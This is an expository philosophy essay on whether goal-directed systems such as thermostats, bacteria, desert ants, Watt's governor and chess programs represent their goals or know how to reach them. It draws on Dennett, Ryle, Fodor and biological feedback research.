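# Knowing how without representing the goal: adaptive behaviour and the intentional stance

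## Three questions about systems that act adaptively

Adaptive behaviour changes with circumstances in a way that serves some end, such as holding a temperature, finding food or getting home. People, other animals, single cells and some quite simple machines all behave adaptively. This raises the question, in both philosophy of mind and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), of how much a system's success at a task reveals about what is inside it. Some philosophers credit anything that reliably reaches a goal with an inner grasp of the goal, or with knowing how to reach it. Others hold that a suitable mechanism can reach the goal without either. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever its inner workings.

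Four examples show the range of these systems. A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a chosen temperature, the set point, and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating runs for longer, but the room stays near the set point unless the boiler is too weak. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* reaches food although it cannot steer. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of nutrients around it is rising, so its runs toward food last longer than its runs away from it, and it drifts toward the food.

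The other two examples are animals. The psychologist B. F. Skinner devised a box in which a rat gets food by pressing a bar, and rats in such boxes have been a standard subject of psychology ever since. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, where it forages alone for arthropods killed by the heat. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, a single trip can cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour. The ant must then find a nest entrance that is hard to see. It does so mainly by path integration, which *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* defines as keeping a continually updated record of one's direction and distance from the start of a journey. The ant gets direction from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from its strides and the visual flow produced by its movement.

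One can ask about each of these systems whether its behaviour tends toward an end state, whether anything inside it represents that end state, and whether it knows how to do what it does. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

### Does the behaviour tend toward an end state?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach one end state from varied starts and despite disturbance, whatever produces it. An observer can check this from outside by starting the system in different places, getting in its way and seeing where it ends up. The thermostat passes this test easily, but a clock fails. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) pointed out in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a clock moves in an orderly way, but its movement tends toward no final condition, and the purpose it serves is its maker's. A torpedo that seeks its target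 is different, because its own behaviour is directed at reaching the target.

A frog's strike at a fly is a borderline case. The strike is so fast that signals from the eye probably have no time to correct it once it has begun. Frogs can hit flies in many different positions, but the strike does not adjust to a fly that moves while it is under way. Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on which disturbances are being considered.

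It also depends on which end state one names. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If training had taught the mouse only a series of bodily motions, then with the bar moved an inch farther away it would stop after four steps and jab at the empty air. Dennett took it as obvious that the mouse would take a fifth step instead. If he is right, the behaviour tends toward the bar's going down, and not just toward a certain pattern of muscle contractions. The example doesn't settle whether the behaviour also tends toward the mouse's getting food, since for a trained animal in a working box the two outcomes nearly always occur together.

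### Does anything inside represent the end state?

A representation is a state that stands for something else and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. A map of a town, for example, is inaccurate if it shows a bridge where there is none. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for the end state and guides behaviour because it stands for that end state. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical state to stand for anything, but even this rough definition shows that whether a system represents its goal is a separate question.

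A bacterium reaches food from many starting points, so its behaviour is goal-directed. It needs only to compare the current nutrient concentration with some trace of the concentration a moment ago. That comparison need not represent where the food is or the state of having reached it. Reaching the food therefore does not establish that the cell represents its goal, though one could still argue that it does so in some weaker sense.

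*O Ant, Where Art Thou* (2017), an essay on the ant blog The Daily Ant, makes the same point with salmon travelling to their mating grounds and children following their parents' clues to a hidden piece of matzo. The children don't know where in the house the matzo is until they find it, and that would still be true if better clues made the search quicker and more reliable. The essay credits the idea to the philosopher Tyler Burge and adds that desert ants are more sophisticated than such salmon.

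The evidence for the ants comes from moving them. In work on a related species, *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, researchers caught ants at a feeder 125 centimetres from the nest and put them down 50 centimetres to the left or right. The ants first walked toward where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them. The ten ants moved to the left walked about 48 centimetres on average before turning toward the real nest, and the fourteen moved to the right walked about 65. The smell or look of the nest cannot have guided them over that first stretch, or they would have headed straight for it. They were guided by something they carried with them, which was no longer accurate after the move.

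A state that can be wrong about where the nest lies is a good candidate for a representation of its location. The same experiment shows that such a state does not guarantee arrival. For half a metre the inner record governed the ants' behaviour and led them to the wrong place, so if they did represent their goal, they needed other cues to reach it. When a *Cataglyphis* ant fails to find the entrance where its record says it should be, it makes up for the error by running in loops of increasing size around that spot. It searches more widely after a longer trip, when more error will have built up. For the last stretch it relies on what it sees, and then on a plume of carbon dioxide from the nest, as *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* describes. Following a plume is much closer to what the bacterium does. A single walk home can therefore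 include one stretch in which an inner record of the nest seems to guide the ant and another in which no such record is needed.

### Does the system know how to do what it does?

Epistemologists distinguish knowledge-that from knowledge-how. Knowledge-that is knowledge of a fact, such as knowing that the nest lies to the north. Knowledge-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim, play the piano or find the way home. Philosophers have long disputed whether knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that, but both terms can be used without taking a side.

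Knowledge-how also differs from mere ability, the power to bring about a result dependably without knowing how to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports an example from Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and he cannot stand the tapping. Susie therefore annoys Joe whenever she tries to. She has the ability and has the goal in mind, yet most people would deny that she knows how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what bothers him.

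Philosophers disagree more about a converse case, that of a pianist who loses her arms. Some say that she still knows how to play, although she no longer can. Others answer that she keeps a general ability to play and has lost only the means to exercise it. On either view, her failure to perform does not show that she lacks the knowledge.

The rat presses the lever dependably, and careful experiments might show that it does so because it represents the food. Neither finding would show that the rat knows how to get food, because Susie also gets her result dependably and represents it. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), a lecture given in 1945, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted drill with training. His example of drill is a circus seal, which performs complicated tricks perfectly but from habit, without exercising intelligence.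 An army recruit who is trained to shoot or read a map learns to judge his own performance and correct his mistakes. A rat pressing a bar in an unchanging box might be drilled or trained in this sense, and an observer could not tell which by counting presses alone.

Ordinary speech is not much help in deciding whether the same sort of state explains an ant's walk and a hiker's. People readily say that ants know how to carry food back to their nest, and few would say that a thermostat knows how to heat a room, but these are only habits of speech. The ant and the hiker both reach a goal, but they may differ in how far they can revise what they do for a reason.

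### Being about something and doing something on purpose

The word "intentional" has two senses in this literature, and they bear on different questions. In the technical philosophical sense, intentionality is a mental state's power to be about something or to represent it. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather. Fears, hopes and memories have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow that can be aimed at different targets.

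The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality. It struck him that a state can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Similarly, if the displaced ant's inner record is about a nest at a certain place, it is about a nest that is not there.

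To do something intentionally, in the everyday sense, is to do it on purpose. A person can open an umbrella intentionally in this sense but can't hold a belief about the weather intentionally, because a belief is not an action. Ryle contrasts a clumsy man who trips with a clown who takes the same tumble on purpose as part of his act. Only the clown is using knowledge of how to tumble. Nearly all sides of the debate over knowledge-how agree that anyone who does a thing intentionally knows how to do it. Whether a system acts on purpose therefore matters to whether it has knowledge-how, while aboutness matters to whether anything inside it represents its goal.

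Dennett's phrase "intentional stance" uses "intentional" in its technical sense. In 1971 he capitalized the word to distinguish this sense from the ordinary one, and he treated intentionality mainly as a feature of the language people use to describe minds. The mark of such language is that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

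### Where the questions came from

The three questions have separate origins, all within about thirty years. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Their 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, counts the paper as central to the founding of cybernetics, then a new field of work on complex systems. They mainly proposed reserving the old word "teleological" for behaviour that is continually corrected according to the remaining distance from the goal. Talk of purpose had become discredited among scientists because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, and Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to retain the idea of purpose without that requirement.

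Ryle gave his lecture in London on 5 November 1945, as president of the Aristotelian Society. He argued that philosophers had wrongly tried to reduce knowledge-how to knowledge of facts. Dougherty, in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, dates the continuing discussion of knowledge-how from that address. Ryle returned to the theme in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which Dennett read as an undergraduate in 1960 before writing his dissertation under Ryle's supervision. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett recalls thinking that he had learned almost nothing from Ryle until, on the eve of his oral examination in 1965, he compared two drafts and found Ryle's outlook on nearly every page of the later one.

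Six years later, Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (*Journal of Philosophy*) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess-playing computer, whose moves an opponent can best predict by working out which move would be most rational. Dennett thought it did not matter whether the computer really had beliefs, since the definition does not require them and the predictions are the same either way. He added that because such predictions assume no particular design, their success cannot confirm any particular account of what is inside the system.

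## How a system reaches a goal without representing it

An old-fashioned household thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the room's temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact, completing a circuit that turns on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the contact, and the boiler stops. The room then loses heat through its walls, and the cycle starts again. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip meets it at a higher or lower temperature.

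Engineers call this negative feedback because the effects of a change in the system counteract that change. The loop compensates for an open window although nothing in it detects windows. It responds only to the cooling and would respond the same way to a cold night. The strip does not measure how far the room is below the set point, since the contact is either open or closed. Whether the contact's position represents the chosen temperature depends on what counts as a representation.

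### The dispute over Watt's governor

Philosophers have argued at more length about another feedback device, the centrifugal governor. In 1788 James Watt adapted the governor, already common in mills, to keep a steam engine at a steady speed while its load varied. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so when they rise they partly close the valve and slow the engine. If a heavier load slows the engine, the arms drop and let in more steam.

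In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as a model for thinking about minds. Most cognitive scientists then held that minds are computational, working by step-by-step operations on internal representations. Van Gelder described how an engineer with this view might regulate a steam engine, and Bechtel sets out the steps in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The device measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change needed and the valve setting that would produce it, adjusts the valve and starts again. It must represent both the actual speed and the desired speed internally. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor does the same job without representing anything, and that minds may be more like the governor than like the computational device.

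He appealed to an equation for the arms that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell:

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r(dφ/dt)

Here φ is the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, n a constant for the gearing, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The first term is the effect of the spinning, which throws the arms outward, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the drag of friction. Once the arms settle at an angle, cos φ = g/(l n²ω²), so a faster engine means a wider angle. A second equation relates the engine's speed to the valve opening, and therefore to the arms. Together the two equations predict what the governor will do, and neither contains a term for the desired speed.

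The dispute was about a different quantity, the engine's present speed. Bechtel thinks the arm angle represents it. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, which is another part of the system that acts on that information. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly. Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use, so the angle stands in for the speed.

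One of van Gelder's four arguments against this reading is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations do say how the arms respond to speed and how the valve responds to the arms, which is what someone puzzled by the governor needs to know. Van Gelder also argued that a mere correlation between arm angle and speed would not amount to representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he also requires a user.

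The other two arguments concern how the parts interact. The arms lag behind the engine's speed except when it runs steadily, so van Gelder denied that the two are even properly correlated. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late and partly wrong. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that arm angle and engine speed continually determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also helps to change.

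Bechtel is more convincing in these last two exchanges. A displaced ant's inner record is also wrong for a while, and it also guides movements that change what it records. His answer to the first argument is weaker, because it shows only that the governor can be described in terms of representation, and the equations already predict its behaviour without that description. Even if his defence succeeds, it covers only a representation of how fast the engine is going, not of how fast it should go, which is the governor's goal.

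The governor also doesn't quite keep the engine at its target speed. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam, so the valve must stay wider open. This requires the arms to stay lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly than before. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the present error, so without an error there would be no correction. Bacteria have a form of feedback without this defect.

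### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli* drifts toward food by chemotaxis, or movement in response to chemicals. A bacterium is too small to do this by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gentle gradient the concentrations at the ends of a cell two micrometres long differ by one part in 10,000. At a concentration to which bacteria respond, a small sample of fluid near either end would hold about 60 molecules of the attractant, and that number fluctuates by about eight through chance, which would obscure the difference.

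They therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, which also swims in runs and tumbles, and the amino acid serine, which attracts it. A rapid mixing device raised the serine around the cells from zero to 0.76 millimolar in about a fifth of a second. By the time they observed the cells, the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell comparing its two ends would have detected no difference. The cells nevertheless swam in unusually smooth, straight lines, and for some changes in concentration they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After a sudden drop in serine, they tumbled frequently for several seconds and returned to normal within twelve seconds. Cells that went through the mixer without a change in concentration swam as usual.

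No direction in that chamber led to more serine. The bacteria behaved as they would when climbing a gradient because the concentration had risen, even though their swimming hadn't caused the rise. Macnab and Koshland concluded that the cells have a rudimentary memory. They suggested that it consists of two opposing responses to the attractant, a fast one that reflects the present and a slow one that reflects the past.

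Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured the memory of *E. coli* by fixing cells in place and exposing them to brief pulses and other changes in stimulus. The cell compares the stimulus over the last second with the stimulus over the three seconds before it, and responds to the difference. In about four seconds, a cell swimming at about 20 micrometres per second covers roughly 80 micrometres, or some forty times its length.

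The chemistry matches Macnab and Koshland's suggestion well. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which activates a messenger protein. The messenger travels to the motors that turn the flagella, the long filaments that propel the cell, and makes a tumble more likely. In the fast response, attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, and the cell tumbles less. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*, a Caltech thesis, gives the average delay between a stimulus and the motors' response as 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

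The slow response is methylation. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. More methyl groups make the receptors more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant. Because the tags accumulate slowly, their number depends on the concentrations of the past several seconds. Segall and colleagues also tested mutants in which both enzymes were defective. These cells responded to concentrations in the last second much as normal cells do, but they made no short-term comparison with the seconds before it. After a small step in concentration, they did not adapt during the observation period of up to twelve seconds.

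Measurements of single cells give similar times. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, changed the attractant concentration around hundreds of cells by ten percent at a time and recorded the activity of CheA. The activity took about ten seconds to adapt. The median cell spent 89 percent of its time running.

### Integral feedback

A simple model shows how methylation does its work. Let a be the activity of the receptors, L the strength of the attractant signal and m the amount of methylation:

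a = m − L

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

In the first equation, attractant lowers activity and methylation raises it. In the second, methylation increases when activity is below a value a₀ and decreases when activity is above it. The constant k determines how fast methylation changes.

Suppose a₀ = 5 and a cell has been in a weak, uniform solution of attractant for some time, with L = 2 and m = 7. Its activity is steady at 5. Then L rises to 5. Methylation has not yet responded, so activity falls to 7 − 5 = 2 and the cell tumbles less. Since activity is now 3 below a₀, m grows, which raises activity until m reaches 10 and activity is back at 5. During this recovery, activity follows the curve a = 5 − 3e^(−kt). If k is 0.1 per second, activity reaches 3.9 after ten seconds and 4.6 after twenty. In a cell without working methylation enzymes, k = 0 and activity would stay at 2.

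The total change in m equals k times the gap added up over the whole period. This sum is the integral of the error, so engineers call the mechanism integral feedback. Unlike the governor's correction, this one remains after the error has gone. Methylation stays 3 units higher although activity is exactly where it started. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that a leading model of the bacterial receptors has this structure. They also argued that some form of integral control is necessary for adaptation to stay exact when the cell's protein levels vary widely, as earlier experiments had found it does.

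Exact adaptation lets the cell sense change at any background level. Suppose the cell swims steadily up a gradient, so that L rises by 0.2 every second. Activity then settles at a₀ − 0.2/k, where m grows at the same rate as L. With k = 0.1, activity settles at 3 and stays there for as long as the climb continues. Activity therefore depends on how fast the signal is rising, whatever its level. In *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, Andrews, Yi and Iglesias likewise say that integral feedback acts as a differentiator, a device whose output follows the rate of change of its input. In a real cell, L behaves like the logarithm of the concentration over a wide range, so doubling the concentration has the same effect whether it starts low or high.

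The value a₀ looks like a stored target, but it can arise from reaction rates alone. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, R, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate B × a. Then

dm/dt = R − Ba = B(R/B − a)

This is the earlier equation with k = B and a₀ = R/B. If R is 0.5 and B is 0.1, activity returns to 5. A cell with twice as much CheR would return to 10, just as exactly. Activity settles at 5 because addition and removal balance there. No part of the cell stores the number 5 for another part to compare with the current activity. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes a general design for such loops, in which the output drives one of two opposing processes while the other runs at a constant rate.

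Even if a₀ were a goal, it would not be the goal of reaching food, because a₀ is a level of receptor activity and returning to it does not bring the cell any nearer. The model's three variables correspond to the attractant concentration now, its concentration over the recent past, and the difference between them. None of them corresponds to food or to the direction up the gradient, and the cell does not choose its direction after a tumble.

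The activity carries some information about whether conditions are improving. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, call the output of a cell's sensory system an "internal representation" of its input. In one of their models, a larger kind of cell, which can compare concentrations at its front and back, stays near a peak in concentration. The model tracks the cell's position, velocity and sensory output. When the cell drifts past the peak, the slope around it reverses, the sensory output changes sign and the cell turns back. The sensory output may well represent the local slope, but the model includes the peak's position only as a feature of the surroundings.

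### How little information the cell needs

Since 2021, researchers have measured how much information, in bits, a bacterium gathers as it swims. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to determine before each tumble whether the concentration is rising. Mattingly and colleagues found that in shallow gradients, where concentration varies over millimetres to centimetres, the receptors supply only about a hundredth of a bit per second.

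Even a hundredth of a bit per second allows a cell to climb the gradient at about 6 percent of its swimming speed, according to the upper limit that Mattingly and colleagues derived for climbing speed at a given rate of information. The real cells they tracked climbed at about 66 percent of the maximum that their information allowed. A typical cell almost never has enough information to determine reliably whether it is heading the right way, but a slight bias repeated over many runs carries it up the gradient.

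In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that noise in a bacterium's own signalling limits what it can learn more than the random arrival of molecules at its surface, which biologists had long supposed was the limit. In very shallow gradients, the cells capture at most about 1.4 percent of the information that the arriving molecules carry. The limit on a cell's speed rises only with the square root of the information, so a hundredfold loss of information lowers that limit tenfold. According to Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a simulated cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster than a realistic one.

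In a longer analysis, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) attributes this tolerance to how bacteria move. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel on average and leave the drift unchanged. The amoeba *Dictyostelium* compares concentrations across its body and moves in the direction it detects, so noise sends it the wrong way and slows its progress. If Endres is right, bacteria do tolerably well on poor information partly because they never estimate which way the gradient rises. His argument assumes weak gradients and independent errors. Better information would still help a bacterium, since the ideal cells in the simulation climbed faster.

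In *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System*, Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues (2025) used recordings of two motors on the same cell to estimate how much of the signal reaches the motors. The more closely the motors agree, the more information they must share from a common signal. In three normal cells, the state of one motor carried at least 0.1 to 0.4 bits about the signalling molecules, and at most 0.5 to 0.8 bits. By their estimate, the sensory side supplies no more than 0.04 bits in weak gradients and about 0.4 bits in steep ones, so the link to the motors rarely limits the cell. The sample is small, but cells with defective methylation enzymes gave much lower figures, as expected if the shared signal comes mainly from the chemotaxis pathway.

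More information does not guarantee better navigation. In the models of Das and ten Wolde, how well a cell navigates shallow gradients depends on how much information flows from the surroundings to its sensory output, and from that output, through the cell's movement, to what it senses next. If the cell's movements respond too strongly to this output, both flows are large but the cell navigates badly.

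The bacterium reaches its goal dependably with an internal state that carries very little information even about its current heading. These results weaken the common inference that anything that reaches its goal dependably must have an accurate internal grasp of its situation. They don't prove that the state represents nothing, since an unreliable fuel gauge still represents the fuel.

### Persistence and plasticity

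Several philosophers of the mid-twentieth century, the best known being Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to say what thermostats, bacteria and people have in common without looking inside them. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews this tradition and takes Nagel's 1977 version as its main example. Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system. One is plasticity, which means the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. The other is persistence, which means internal adjustments keep the system on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of the blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent however much a person drinks or sweats.

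The thermostat and the bacterium have both marks, but a marble in a bowl seems to have them too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, by many paths, and rolls back if nudged. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement, orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the adjustment must be able to vary independently. A room can cool while the boiler stays off if the wire has broken, and a mutant bacterium can meet a rise in attractant without any change in methylation. But the marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back.

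This marks a real difference between the marble and the bacterium, but it is less clear that the difference matters to whether something has a goal. One could equally call the marble goal-directed, as the simplest case of behaviour that tends toward an end state. "Goal-directed" would then be a weak description, and nobody would be tempted to infer from it that the system represents its goal.

A search for something that doesn't exist is harder for Nagel's definition to accommodate. Okasha's example is a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon seems as goal-directed as any other, but it will never reach the end state, and it can't be correcting its course by its distance from a stream that isn't there. A defender of Nagel can reply that the salmon would have reached the stream had it not dried up. But the salmon would also have done many other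 things in other circumstances, and the definition doesn't determine which of these behaviours reveals its goal.

Even when an animal succeeds, its goal can remain in doubt, as it did with Dennett's mouse. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant, but it probably benefits them by keeping them away from predators. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that they follow the light. Macnab and Koshland did something similar with bacteria when they separated a rise in concentration from any movement toward a source. Such experiments rule out some candidate goals but don't always leave only one.

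The bacteria in Macnab and Koshland's chamber were, in a sense, climbing toward something that wasn't there. Their behaviour is easy to explain, because a rise in concentration is enough to make them swim smoothly. The behaviour of an explorer looking for El Dorado is harder to explain. There is no city of gold to affect him, and he would reject most of the real cities he found. To explain why he rejects them, we seem to need to mention what he thinks he is looking for.

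Okasha concludes that behaviour alone can't define goal-directedness. In his view, either goal-directed systems share an inner state that represents the end state, or people group them together only because they all look purposeful. This is persuasive if goal-directedness is a natural kind, a class whose members share some underlying nature. But systems with nothing in common internally can still converge on an end state. The thermostat and the bacterium do so by quite different means, and neither explanation requires the system to represent the goal.

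### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea keeps persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness but looks for their cause outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), and later with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, he proposed that a goal-directed thing moves within something larger that guides it, which he calls a field. Because the field extends well beyond the thing it guides, the thing remains under its influence even when it strays. This explains how it can recover from disturbances and reach the same goal from many starting points.

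The bacterium fits this account very well. The nutrient gradient extends over a region thousands of times longer than the cell, so it can bias the cell's next run wherever the cell tumbles. The cell doesn't need to represent the direction of the food, because the arrangement of molecules in the water already provides it. If the gradient guides the cell, removing it should stop the cell's progress toward food while leaving its machinery intact. In a uniform solution, bacteria do swim about without getting anywhere in particular.

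However, a field can only be part of the explanation. Mutants that cannot methylate their receptors properly may be in the same gradient as normal cells and still fail to make the comparison that lets normal cells use it. Gravity is also a field, so the account alone does not exclude the marble.

The displaced ants are a more serious difficulty for McShea's theory. They first walked toward a bare patch of ground, and nothing spread out from it to guide them. The sky may have given them their compass bearing, but a record they had brought with them made that bearing the right one to follow. McShea allows that in animals that want things, the guiding field can lie within the nervous system, where it is larger than the particular movements it directs. This extends the theory to ants and people, but it gives up the contrast with inner guidance that made the theory distinctive for the bacterium.

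## What counts as representing a goal

The displaced ants walked to a bare patch of ground because of an internal state they carried with them, and an explorer looking for El Dorado seems to have something in mind that stands for the city. Whether a thermostat or a bacterium has anything comparable depends on what a physical state must do to stand for a goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required much more of such a state than Dennett, who required very little.

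### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, from the early 1980s, distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Chandler (2000) quotes his definition of explicit representation in *On Being Inexplicit*. A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item with that meaning, such as a string of symbols, where the item can affect what the system does, and if it has a mechanism for reading the item. A digital thermostat that stores the number 20 and compares each temperature reading with it represents its set point explicitly.

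A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. If a delivery robot stores the statements that the depot is on Mill Street and that Mill Street is closed, it implicitly represents that the depot's street is closed, even if it never draws that conclusion.

Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, it displays 4 without looking up a stored rule, because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to the rules of arithmetic. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with a calculator that finds its answers in a stored table, whose entries would be explicit representations. A user might notice no difference between the two.

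In Dennett's best-known case of this sort, the designer of a chess program attributed a goal to a rival program, telling him that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

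Fodor held that every belief or desire involves an internal token, a particular physical item that carries its content. If someone goes to the kitchen because she wants tea, some state of her brain stands for her having tea and helps cause her to walk there. He summed up part of this view in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor conceded that people ascribe beliefs and desires where there is no token, much as they call impure liquids "water". But according to Chandler, he thought such ascriptions explain nothing. An explanation of behaviour should name a cause, and a desire that exists nowhere in the system cannot cause anything.

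### How the queen comes out

If the program has no such token, something else in it must make the designer's remark true. Cummins (1986) considered the possibilities in *Inexplicit Information*. The program might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, and use that rule during a game to construct the goal of moving the queen. The goal would then be explicit, so Cummins assumed that this never happens.

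The tendency could come from the order in which the program carries out its steps. Cummins imagines a fault-diagnosis program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Being at the capacitor step carries the information that the power supply works, although the program's memory may hold no such statement. A chess program might likewise consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. If it also rates aggressive moves highly, it will find few good moves for the other pieces early in a game and will soon turn to the queen.

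The tendency could also depend on the opponents. Cummins describes directions to his house that give only left and right turns and the number of intersections and houses to count. Anyone who follows them from the right starting point will arrive, but nobody could work out where he lives from the directions alone, because the information is partly in the layout of the streets. Similarly, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good players respond to these by forcing its queen out. Cummins says that in that case early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.

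The chess program might instead contain an instruction to move the queen early and simply carry it out. Cummins denies that even this would amount to a belief. The program can use its representations of the pieces' positions as premises in its reasoning, but it only executes the instruction and cannot reason from it or test it against evidence. Cummins compares such a program to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does not represent a rule about stretching.

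These mechanisms would produce different behaviour. If strong opponents force the queen out, it will stay at home against a weak one. If the tendency comes from the order of search, the queen will come out against almost anyone, and a programmer could stop it by lowering the score for aggression. The designer's remark predicts the same behaviour in every case, so it helps an opponent but is little help to a programmer who wants to repair the program. Fodor was therefore right to suspect that such ascriptions leave out the cause. But Cummins names causes without finding a token that means "move the queen early", so a causal explanation does not always need one.

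Chandler tries to give tacit desires more explanatory force by appealing to biological function. On his account, an organism tacitly desires a result if one of its traits has the function of producing that result and no internal state has the function of activating the trait for that purpose. His example is a fungus that forms a loop and strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against it. Something in the fungus indicates that a worm is there, but nothing represents a dead worm. Chandler says the fungus nevertheless wants to kill the worm, because killing it is the function of the loop. A planet has no tacit desire to follow Kepler's laws, because its motion has no function.

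This deals well with planets, but it doesn't fit the chess program as Chandler believes it does. He treats early queen moves as a function of the program's behaviour, but in Dennett's story they are a weakness. If the programmers designed the program to win, then on Chandler's account its tacit desire should be to win, and moving the queen early is only a side effect.

### Conditions on a representation

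Philosophers who think that a representation must be more than a useful description have proposed several conditions. One is that it can be wrong, as the displaced ants' inner record was. A footprint fails this condition because it cannot be wrong about the foot that made it. A goal representation must instead be able to go unfulfilled. If a shopping list and a till receipt both include milk but there is none in the bag, the receipt is mistaken, while the list is merely unfulfilled.

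Another condition is that the system can use the representation when the thing it stands for is absent, as a driver at home can plan a route from a map. Part of this condition is trivial for goals, since an unreached goal is always absent. The harder part is using the representation to do more than respond immediately, for example to make a plan or compare one goal with another.

It also matters whether the state has its effects because of what it stands for. A dictionary can hold a door open because of its weight, but the definitions inside make no difference.

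The philosopher Fred Dretske offered an account of how a physical state can be wrong. As Spitzer sets it out, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function. A smoke alarm has that function even when burnt toast sets it off, so it can be wrong. States can acquire functions through design, learning or natural selection.

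Spitzer argues that tacit representations meet Dretske's standard because a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers gave them that function. But she relies on an everyday sense of "information". A fire alarm carries information about fire by changing its state when there is one. The circuits don't carry information about addition in this way, because neither their design nor the rules of arithmetic change.

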